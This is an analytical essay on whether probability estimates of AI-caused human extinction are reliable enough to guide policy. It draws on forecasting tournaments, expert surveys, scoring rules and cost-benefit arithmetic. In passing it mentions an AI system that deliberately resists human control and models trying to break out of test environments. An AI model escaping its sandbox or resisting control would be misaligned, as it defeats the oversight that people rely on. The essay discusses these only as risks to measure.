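The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions, but it also included questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 out of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests:

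| Test of AI systems | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results stemmed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they clearly weren't independent. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives a much higher figure, about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

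The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid progress as well as knowledge of AI.

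Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

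These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's side claims. They wrote in 2024 that anyone who trusted the tournament's extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast worse. In this tournament, the experts forecast just as well overall and better on AI. The claim also fits badly with the rest of their argument, since they deny that skill on other questions is any evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction.

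The Institute also checked whether participants with better short-term accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of each long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official therefore can't use the results to choose between the AI experts' median estimate for extinction and the superforecasters'.

This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if forecasting skill doesn't carry over to extinction, but there are other explanations. The participants were similar in skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, and 38 questions may be too few to measure such small differences. If a company hired only excellent drivers and gave them a short test, the scores might not predict who has accidents, even though driving skill matters.

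More of the forecasting questions will resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. Even a clear win for the experts would show only that they were better at predicting how soon AGI would arrive, which is a separate question from whether it would kill everyone.

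### The AI Risks Outlook

Forecasts of smaller disasters caused by AI would be more relevant to extinction estimates than forecasts of hydrogen prices. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate how likely AI is to cause harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Tetlock is involved in the project and is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the Institute's *About FRI*. The Outlook appears to be the dashboard of language models' forecasts that the Institute launched in September 2026.

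According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill 10% of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, but none of these figures is an extinction probability.

Harford thinks the smaller losses are an advantage of the project, because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger ones. They will certainly show more quickly whether the forecasters are any good. If the Outlook gave a 20% chance to a billion-pound loss each year and five such losses happened in five years, its users would know something was wrong. The largest disasters offer no such test, because if 2030 passes without one, the result will favour a forecaster who said 0.05% over one who said 0.5% by only 1.005 to 1.

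The smaller disasters may also have different causes than extinction would. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel most often expected an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A forecaster who predicted such events well would show that she understands unreliable software and criminals. She might still know little about a system that deliberately resists human control, which is the fear behind most extinction estimates.

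The Outlook's forecasters have an impressive record on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the best AI systems were level with superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that the recent tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

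AI systems could make the table of non-events much more practical. Few people could research 30,000 unlikely events, but an AI system can do it quickly. Developers can also give the system only the information available before some past date and check how well it predicts what followed. They could soon find out whether, on ordinary subjects, events that an AI forecaster gives a 1 in 10,000 chance happen about that often.

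Showing that this skill extends to AI catastrophe would be harder. Telling the Future credits much of the machines' success to looking up historical frequencies and analysing them in detail, and there are none for AI extinction. The skill has also carried over poorly to much less exotic questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Experts the blog consulted thought that newer systems were still behind the best superforecasters. An official deciding whether to restrict AI faces the same kind of conditional question, about how restrictions would affect the chance of catastrophe.

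## How forecasting accuracy falls with distance in time

The 2022 tournament's short-term results cover about three years, but its extinction question covered the 78 years to 2100. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say this distance makes forecasts hard to check, and they think reciprocal scoring might solve that problem. But forecasts may also be less accurate over longer periods, and scoring them differently would not fix that.

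### Calibration and discrimination

As a forecaster looks further ahead, her probabilities may lose calibration, meaning that they stop matching how often events happen. She may also get worse at discrimination, which is the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones, even if her probabilities stay perfectly calibrated.

Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100 in her town:

| Forecast made | Probability she gives | Number of days | Days with rain |
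|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| One day ahead | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| One month ahead | 20% | 100 | 20 |

Her calibration is perfect at both distances. But her month-ahead forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic, because they give every day the same probability. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.07 at the shorter distance to 0.16 a month ahead.

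Forecasters can also be better at calibration than at discrimination. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about their grants, such as whether a charity would expand into new countries. The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but their discrimination score was only 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. Their Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

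Prieto found no clear link between accuracy and distance in time. But only 13% of the foundation's predictions were made four or more years ahead, and he suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. The people who wrote the predictions also usually decided whether they had come true.

### Tetlock's first study

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 experts. He asked, for example, whether a governing party would keep its majority or whether a country's growth would speed up. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes cite this as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead.

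The experts' scores, which Open Philanthropy reproduces from the book, were poor at both short and long range, but they fell much less with distance than the phrase suggests. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes on questions one or two years ahead, and about 13% on longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. The typical gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16.

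### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts once the time had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

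The table gives Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster is an imaginary one who knows in advance what share of the changes will happen and gives that share as the probability for every case.

| Subject and distance | Share that happened | Base-rate forecaster | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
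| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's error scores rise partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes harder to guess regardless of skill. The base-rate forecaster's score rises too. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the base-rate forecaster's, but the border forecasters' advantage had shrunk from about a third to about an eighth.

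Discrimination explains most of the difference between the two subjects. Averaged over all three distances, calibration was good for specialists and non-specialists on both. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up commentary by the same researchers, measured discrimination with a statistic equivalent to how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while non-specialists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from 86% to about 75%.

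Forecasts of nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead were better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not than forecasts of borders five years ahead. The researchers credit the political scientist Daniel Treisman with the likely explanation that proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs the technical means and a strong motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Treisman also argues that longer-range forecasting is sometimes easier. In his research, the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

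The results have large caveats, most of which Tetlock and colleagues state. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became nuclear powers under the study's definition, and the five-year result depends on Pakistan alone. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10%, and to enter zero for any chance they thought was nearer to zero than to 10%. The tournament medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, would both have rounded to zero, so the best evidence on accuracy at 25 years can't show whether anyone can tell a small risk from a very small one.

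### Why older forecasts are little help

Many forecasts have been made ten or more years ahead, but few can be scored. Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies of such forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, then commissioned another. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can easily be compared with the real figure. But a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to judge, because a chess computer might count, and so might a program that passes an IQ test and can do nothing else. Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration.

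Even precise forecasts can be hard to score fairly. One from 1975 described the antennas that space-communication stations would have in 1985. The study Muehlhauser commissioned marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. He finds several such judgements counterintuitive and draws no strong conclusions from the study.

People repeat old predictions that look brilliant or absurd and forget the rest, which further distorts the record and lets a writer find examples for either side. Forecasters can also earn a good record by answering easy questions, such as whether the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test must compare their results with those of a simple method, and Muehlhauser found that old studies rarely allow such a test.

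He complains that evidence is missing but doesn't claim that long-range forecasting fails. He later added a note pointing readers to the 2023 study, which supplied some of that evidence, though only for two subjects.

### Estimates for 2070 and 2100

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate for 2070 reached 49 years ahead, nearly twice as far as the longest forecasts Tetlock and colleagues could score. They extrapolated further by fitting a curve to their results. On that curve, shortly after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50%, while nuclear specialists still do better than that at 100 years. But the curve was fitted to results at only three distances in time, and always answering 50% is a very low standard for events that rarely happen.

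A more relevant part of the study concerns nuclear war. In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score so far. That doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' estimates for 2047 and 2097, because their averages for those years are almost the same. The specialists may also have been lucky. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack.

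Long periods also create a problem of arithmetic. If the risk is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 10% risk every five years comes to 41% over 25 years, but most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years did not raise their later estimates that much. For AI, the same calculation turns Hubinger's 10% per decade into about 54% by 2100 if the rate stays constant. Someone who gives 10% for both the next decade and the whole period to 2100 must think nearly all the danger comes in that first decade.

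### Wider ranges, base rates or silence

If accuracy falls with distance in time, a forecaster predicting a date or a temperature could reflect this by giving a wider range. This works badly for an event that either happens or doesn't, because the forecaster gives a single probability. Moving that probability towards 50% to express ignorance would treat every remote danger as about as likely to happen as not.

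The usual remedy is to move the forecast towards the base rate, which gives up discrimination to protect calibration, as the weather forecaster does a month ahead. But a base rate requires a reference class, and the classes proposed for AI extinction give different rates. Suppose an official moves the AI experts' median of 3% halfway to the base rate. She gets about 1.5% if she uses the lowest of Freitas-Groff's starting points, 1 in 10,000, and nearly 10% if she uses the highest, 1 in 6. Her answer varies more than sixfold depending on the starting point, and she can't justify choosing one over another.

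A policymaker could also decline to use a number. The essay *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* comes close to recommending this, because it compares one tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, which measure belief. Tetlock and colleagues object that giving the best forecasters no weight implies complete certainty that their past skill no longer matters.

Their objection is fair for subjects like proliferation, where specialists have shown some skill over 25 years. No such record exists for forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, so an official loses little by ignoring them. Making these forecasts can still be worthwhile. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn how good they were.

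### If the danger comes within ten years

Defenders of the estimates can reply that a forecast for 2100 is largely a forecast for the 2030s if superhuman AI arrives in the next ten years and the greatest danger comes soon afterwards. Several of the public estimates from 2026 also use short periods. Hubinger's covers ten years, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the MIT researchers' panel both gave estimates for five.

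AI has been hard to forecast even at close range, though the reply is right that the calendar date in the question can exaggerate the difficulty. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions whose answers were known by June 2023 and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. Forecasts at both distances were only narrowly better than chance and clearly worse than Metaculus's usual forecasts of the same type. Participants expected too little progress on tests of AI systems and too much growth in supercomputers and in the number of research papers.

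A short horizon also doesn't make forecasts reliable when the subject follows no regular pattern, as the border forecasts show. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2033 still has to judge whether people could control it, and nobody has a track record of scored forecasts on that question at any horizon.

A ten-year estimate can even be less stable than one for 2100, because it depends more on when AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and would carry a 10% risk of extinction soon after it arrives. Her estimate for 2100 is 9%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival by 2036, her ten-year estimate is 5%. If she lowers that chance to 10% and moves the other 40 points to later in the century, her ten-year estimate falls to 1%, while her estimate for 2100 stays at 9%.

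### How AI timelines have moved

Forecasters have changed their timing estimates by large amounts. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In both 2016 and 2022, the combined answers gave an even chance by about 2060. A year later, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. With the 10% risk from the example above, that change alone would raise an extinction estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to 3.5%.

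Changing a forecast is reasonable when there is good reason to. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers who learned nothing from it would have been worse forecasters. Most of the revisions have been towards earlier dates, and participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Together, these facts are a good reason to take a ten-year window seriously.

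Researchers' short timelines for AI are a weak reason to trust a particular ten-year probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two questions describe nearly the same machines. Dates this sensitive to wording could easily move later. Short timelines have also failed before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

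## Whether the estimates are biased upward or downward

Forecasters' past revisions suggest that they still expect advanced AI to arrive later than it will. If so, their estimates of the risk of extinction within ten years are probably too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect instead that forecasters overestimate the risk. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they give several reasons why forecasters might do so systematically, and add that such a bias would be hard to notice. If election forecasters always favoured the incumbent, a few elections would reveal the bias, but forecasts of AI extinction can't be checked against a similar series of outcomes.

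### Who goes into AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. People who think AI is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

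But this kind of selection could also make estimates too low, since someone who expects AI to ruin the world has a good reason not to build it. AI researchers don't seem especially fearful as a group. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to have good effects than bad ones. When asked why other people worry about AI, 55% blamed misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

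The 2022 tournament offers a test, because experts on nuclear and biological dangers also estimated the risk from AI. Although they had not chosen careers in AI, their median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues, compared with the AI experts' 3%. Fifteen general specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75%. This order fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the differences are small, and using the nuclear and biological experts' figure instead of the AI experts' would lower the estimate by only a third. The test is imperfect because all these people had agreed to join a tournament about existential risk.

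### Forecasters and the AI safety community

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. They worry that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting, though they don't accuse individual forecasters of bias. This may be true, but it does little to explain the high estimates, because the median estimate from the tournament's superforecasters was about an eighth of the median from its AI experts.

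For the culture around these forecasts, they recommend *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by their Princeton colleagues Ahmed et al. (2024). It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own ways of producing and sharing knowledge, and traces how the group's ideas develop and spread through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks could lead everyone to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building an intellectual world outside universities.

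A community like this could keep repeating a mistake for years. But the ethnography doesn't measure how much the community's habits change anyone's estimate, and they may not always raise it. Bates, for example, entered his argument for an estimate of 1.6% in one of the prize competitions.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The gap could reflect such signalling, but people chose to attend, so it may show only that worried people go to such events. The organisers also asked more than two years after the researchers' survey, offered ranges to choose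 from, and added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to the question.

Detecting signalling would require comparing what the same people say in public and in private. AI Impacts released its survey data without names, so respondents had little to gain by trying to impress anyone.

### Who answers the surveys

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and Narayanan and Kapoor call non-response bias a serious limitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how the survey framed its question about extinction.

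Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered a first question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong interest in AI risk cannot be the reason for that figure.

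This doesn't rule out a difference between people who reply and people who don't. On a similar question, 58% of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. For the median of everyone contacted to fall below 5%, fewer than about 48.6% of the non-respondents would have to hold that view:

(0.15 × 58%) + (0.85 × 48.6%) ≈ 50%.

A gap of nine or ten percentage points would therefore be enough. AI Impacts asked people who declined to take its 2024 survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. One objection was that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems. Sceptics who declined for reasons like these would be missing from the results.

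The known differences in participation bias the estimate in both directions. Women took part about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. If company researchers are more worried than academics, this makes the estimate too low.

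Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences, in which the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. The AI Impacts median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The choice of survey may therefore change the median by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 48-fold gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts.

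### Published medians and lightning strikes

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the tournament's published medians may anchor later forecasts, but this could raise or lower the average forecast. A published median of 3% may draw one person up from 0.1% and another down from 20%. It inflates the average only if it is higher than what people would otherwise have said.

A separate survey of college graduates by the tournament's organisers gives a stronger reason to suspect that the estimates are too high. The organisers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the question in its usual form. A reduction that large would turn an estimate of 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

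AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made the same mistake. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a round number would probably write 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers. The lightning example may itself have anchored people by suggesting that the answer should be very small. The experiment shows that members of the public had no stable probability in mind, but it can't show which way of asking produced more accurate answers.

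### What a scoring rule rewards

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score gives a forecaster with a wide range of estimates an incentive to report the higher end. If she reports a probability of zero and the event happens, her penalty is infinite.

Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The mean is 2.8%. The median is between 0.1% and 1%, or about 0.3% using the geometric midpoint. The table gives the scores she should expect given her beliefs. For both rules, scores closer to zero are better.

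| Probability she reports | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.166 | 0.0322 |
| 2.8% (mean) | −0.127 | 0.0270 |
| 0.3% (median) | −0.164 | 0.0276 |
| 0.01% | −0.256 | 0.0278 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.0278 |

The mean does best under both rules. Reporting the top of her range does slightly worse than reporting the median under the logarithmic score, and worse than every other answer under the Brier score. A low report brings a huge penalty if the event happens, but she thinks that is unlikely, and a high report brings a small penalty every time it doesn't. So the advice to report the high end is wrong if it means the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly say in a footnote that the forecaster has an incentive to report the mean, but they object that the median may be closer to what people intuitively understand by her "true belief".

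The mean doesn't exaggerate the risk, though. Suppose four bags each hold 10,000 balls, of which 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 are red. If someone picks a bag at random and draws one ball, the chance that it is red is 2.8%, which is the mean of the four bags' chances. A gambler who used the median to set odds on red would offer far too generous a payout and lose money.

Officials also need the mean to calculate expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, the mean gives about 222 million expected deaths, while 0.3% gives 24 million.

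Narayanan and Kapoor could make a better objection, that the mean depends mostly on the 10% estimate, which contributes nine-tenths of the 2.8%. If the forecaster cut that estimate's weight from 25% to 5% and divided the rest equally among the other three, the mean would fall to about 0.85%. She can't determine the right weight from past cases or tested theory. This makes her mean unstable, but not necessarily too high. She should also publish the whole range, because a bare 2.8% may mislead readers when she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is 1% or less.

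The logarithmic score cannot have inflated most of the famous estimates. Estimates given in interviews or posts on X are not scored, and the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

### Reasons the estimates may be too low

Some people may understate the risk to avoid sounding alarmist. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, but comparing public and private statements would reveal signalling, and the difference he describes is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Both effects could be real, since giving a high estimate may win approval among AI safety researchers but embarrass a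 chief executive in front of investors.

Companies also have a commercial reason to play down dangers that could bring regulation or drive customers away. The L.A. Times reports that Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of understating how powerful their systems could become. Others suspect the companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products or to get smaller rivals banned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed, and that the 2024 survey found widespread concern among researchers, mostly academics. He also lists people who left AI companies to warn the public, some of whom gave up or risked valuable shares.

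Alexander's evidence is persuasive about sincerity, but it is weaker evidence of the size of the risk, because people who resign to raise the alarm are bound to be more worried than the colleagues who stay.

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Forecasters' record on this is better documented than any of these motives, but it is mainly relevant to estimates with a near deadline.

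Forecasts also depend on whether governments will act, as both Hanania's reader and Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, point out. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without new rules and 4% with them, and thinks there is a 75% chance that governments will introduce them. Her overall estimate is

(0.25 × 20%) + (0.75 × 4%) = 8%.

Her forecast may be sound, but a minister who took 8% to be the risk of doing nothing would understate that risk by more than half. If a forecaster agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions increase the risk, the same mistake would lead the minister to overstate the risk of doing nothing.

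### Why Narayanan and Kapoor leave out downward bias

Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because advocates use only high estimates to justify restrictions. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof for a ban.

Looking only for upward biases is a poor way to assess reliability. An auditor who looked only for overstated profits, because those mislead investors, could not then claim that the company's errors mostly overstated its profits. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor can't infer from a list of upward biases that the estimates are too high overall. They encourage that inference by warning that even the superforecasters' estimates may be "vast overestimates" without adding that they may be underestimates.

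Low estimates can also influence policy. A minister who rejects a safety rule because superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% is relying on that number, and the people exposed to the risk could fairly ask whether it is too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the estimates would be just as strong without their suggestion that the estimates are inflated, because an official who knows neither the size nor the direction of an error cannot correct for it.

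## Which policy uses the argument rules out and which it leaves

An unknown error matters more for some uses of a number than for others. A minister can quote 10% to show that experts are worried even if the right figure is 2%, but cannot then use 10% to judge whether a ban would do more good than harm. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject some uses of AI extinction probabilities much more firmly than others.

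| Use | Narayanan and Kapoor's position |
|---|---|
| Signalling that experts are worried | They accept it, but think plain words work better |
| Ranking AI extinction against other priorities | They reject rankings that rely on the number |
| Weighing a policy's costs and benefits | They reject it |
| Justifying restrictions on open models or AI development | They reject it most firmly |
| Setting a limit on acceptable risk | They don't discuss it, but their argument makes such a limit unenforceable |

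### Signalling and ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using a probability estimate only to convey that some experts are worried. They doubt that it works well for this, because people interpret the same figure so differently. Lina Khan, for example, gave 15% as an optimistic estimate.

Listeners may also assume too much about where the figure came from. Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most percentages people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure, so they naturally assume that an AI researcher's 20% does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely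 believed the number.

Ranking risks is harder to avoid, because governments have to divide their money and attention among them. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority if the estimate were sound. But Hubinger's 10% for AI is a judgement, while Ord's 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid impact is a calculation. The AI figure is 12,000 times higher, and nobody could say how much of that gap reflects a real difference in danger.

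Officials who set aside AI extinction probabilities still have to rank that risk against others when they allocate money. Giving it nothing ranks it last, and giving it something requires choosing an amount. They can consider how well scientists understand the danger and whether more research would help, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't establish where AI extinction should rank.

### Restrictions and risk limits

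Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to using extinction probabilities to justify restrictions, because the people who bear the burden could reasonably reject the estimates. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the dispute over California's SB 1047. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience many of them thought the state was exceeding its authority because its reasons convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

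The argument rules out using extinction probabilities to justify restrictions, but it doesn't rule out every restriction. If a laboratory found that a particular open model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a government could restrict the model by citing that result, without needing an extinction probability. Narayanan and Kapoor might still oppose the restriction, but they would have to argue that it wouldn't work or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

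A legislature doesn't need a forecast to set a limit on acceptable risk, such as the one-in-ten-million ceiling that Price borrowed from aviation, because it is choosing how much danger people should have to accept. But someone must then estimate whether a particular AI system is below that limit, and a sceptic can reject that estimate as easily as any other. A company could also appear to comply by hiring forecasters who give low numbers. A regulator would do better to set limits on things it can observe, such as how often a model tries to break out of its test environment, although someone would still have to judge what rate is too high.

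### A cost-benefit example

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. All eight billion people alive are at risk, and the government values each life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they assess safety rules. The measure is then worth

chance of extinction × 0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million.

The table compares a $1 billion research programme with a halt to AI development, for which $10 trillion is an invented cost.

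| Chance of extinction | Value of cutting it by a tenth | $1 billion programme | $10 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 trillion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 0.01% | $800 billion | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| One in a million | $8 billion | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The programme is worth its cost if the chance of human extinction from AI is above one in 8 million, so an official considering it hardly needs an estimate of that chance. The halt is worth its cost only if the chance is above one in 800, and serious forecasters disagree about whether it is.

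The example assumes that both measures would cut the risk by a tenth, but nobody knows how much either would change it. If the research programme cut a one-in-a-million risk by only a thousandth, it would be worth $80 million, less than it costs. The halt might even make extinction more likely. If an official believes the risk is 1%, and that a halt has a 60% chance of cutting it by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, she expects an average cut of a fiftieth. That is worth $16 trillion, which is more than the halt costs. If she revises those chances slightly, to 55% and 45%, the value drops to $8 trillion, which is less than the halt costs. She could know the exact chance of extinction and still not know which of these judgements to use.

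Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say in their 2025 essay that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size.

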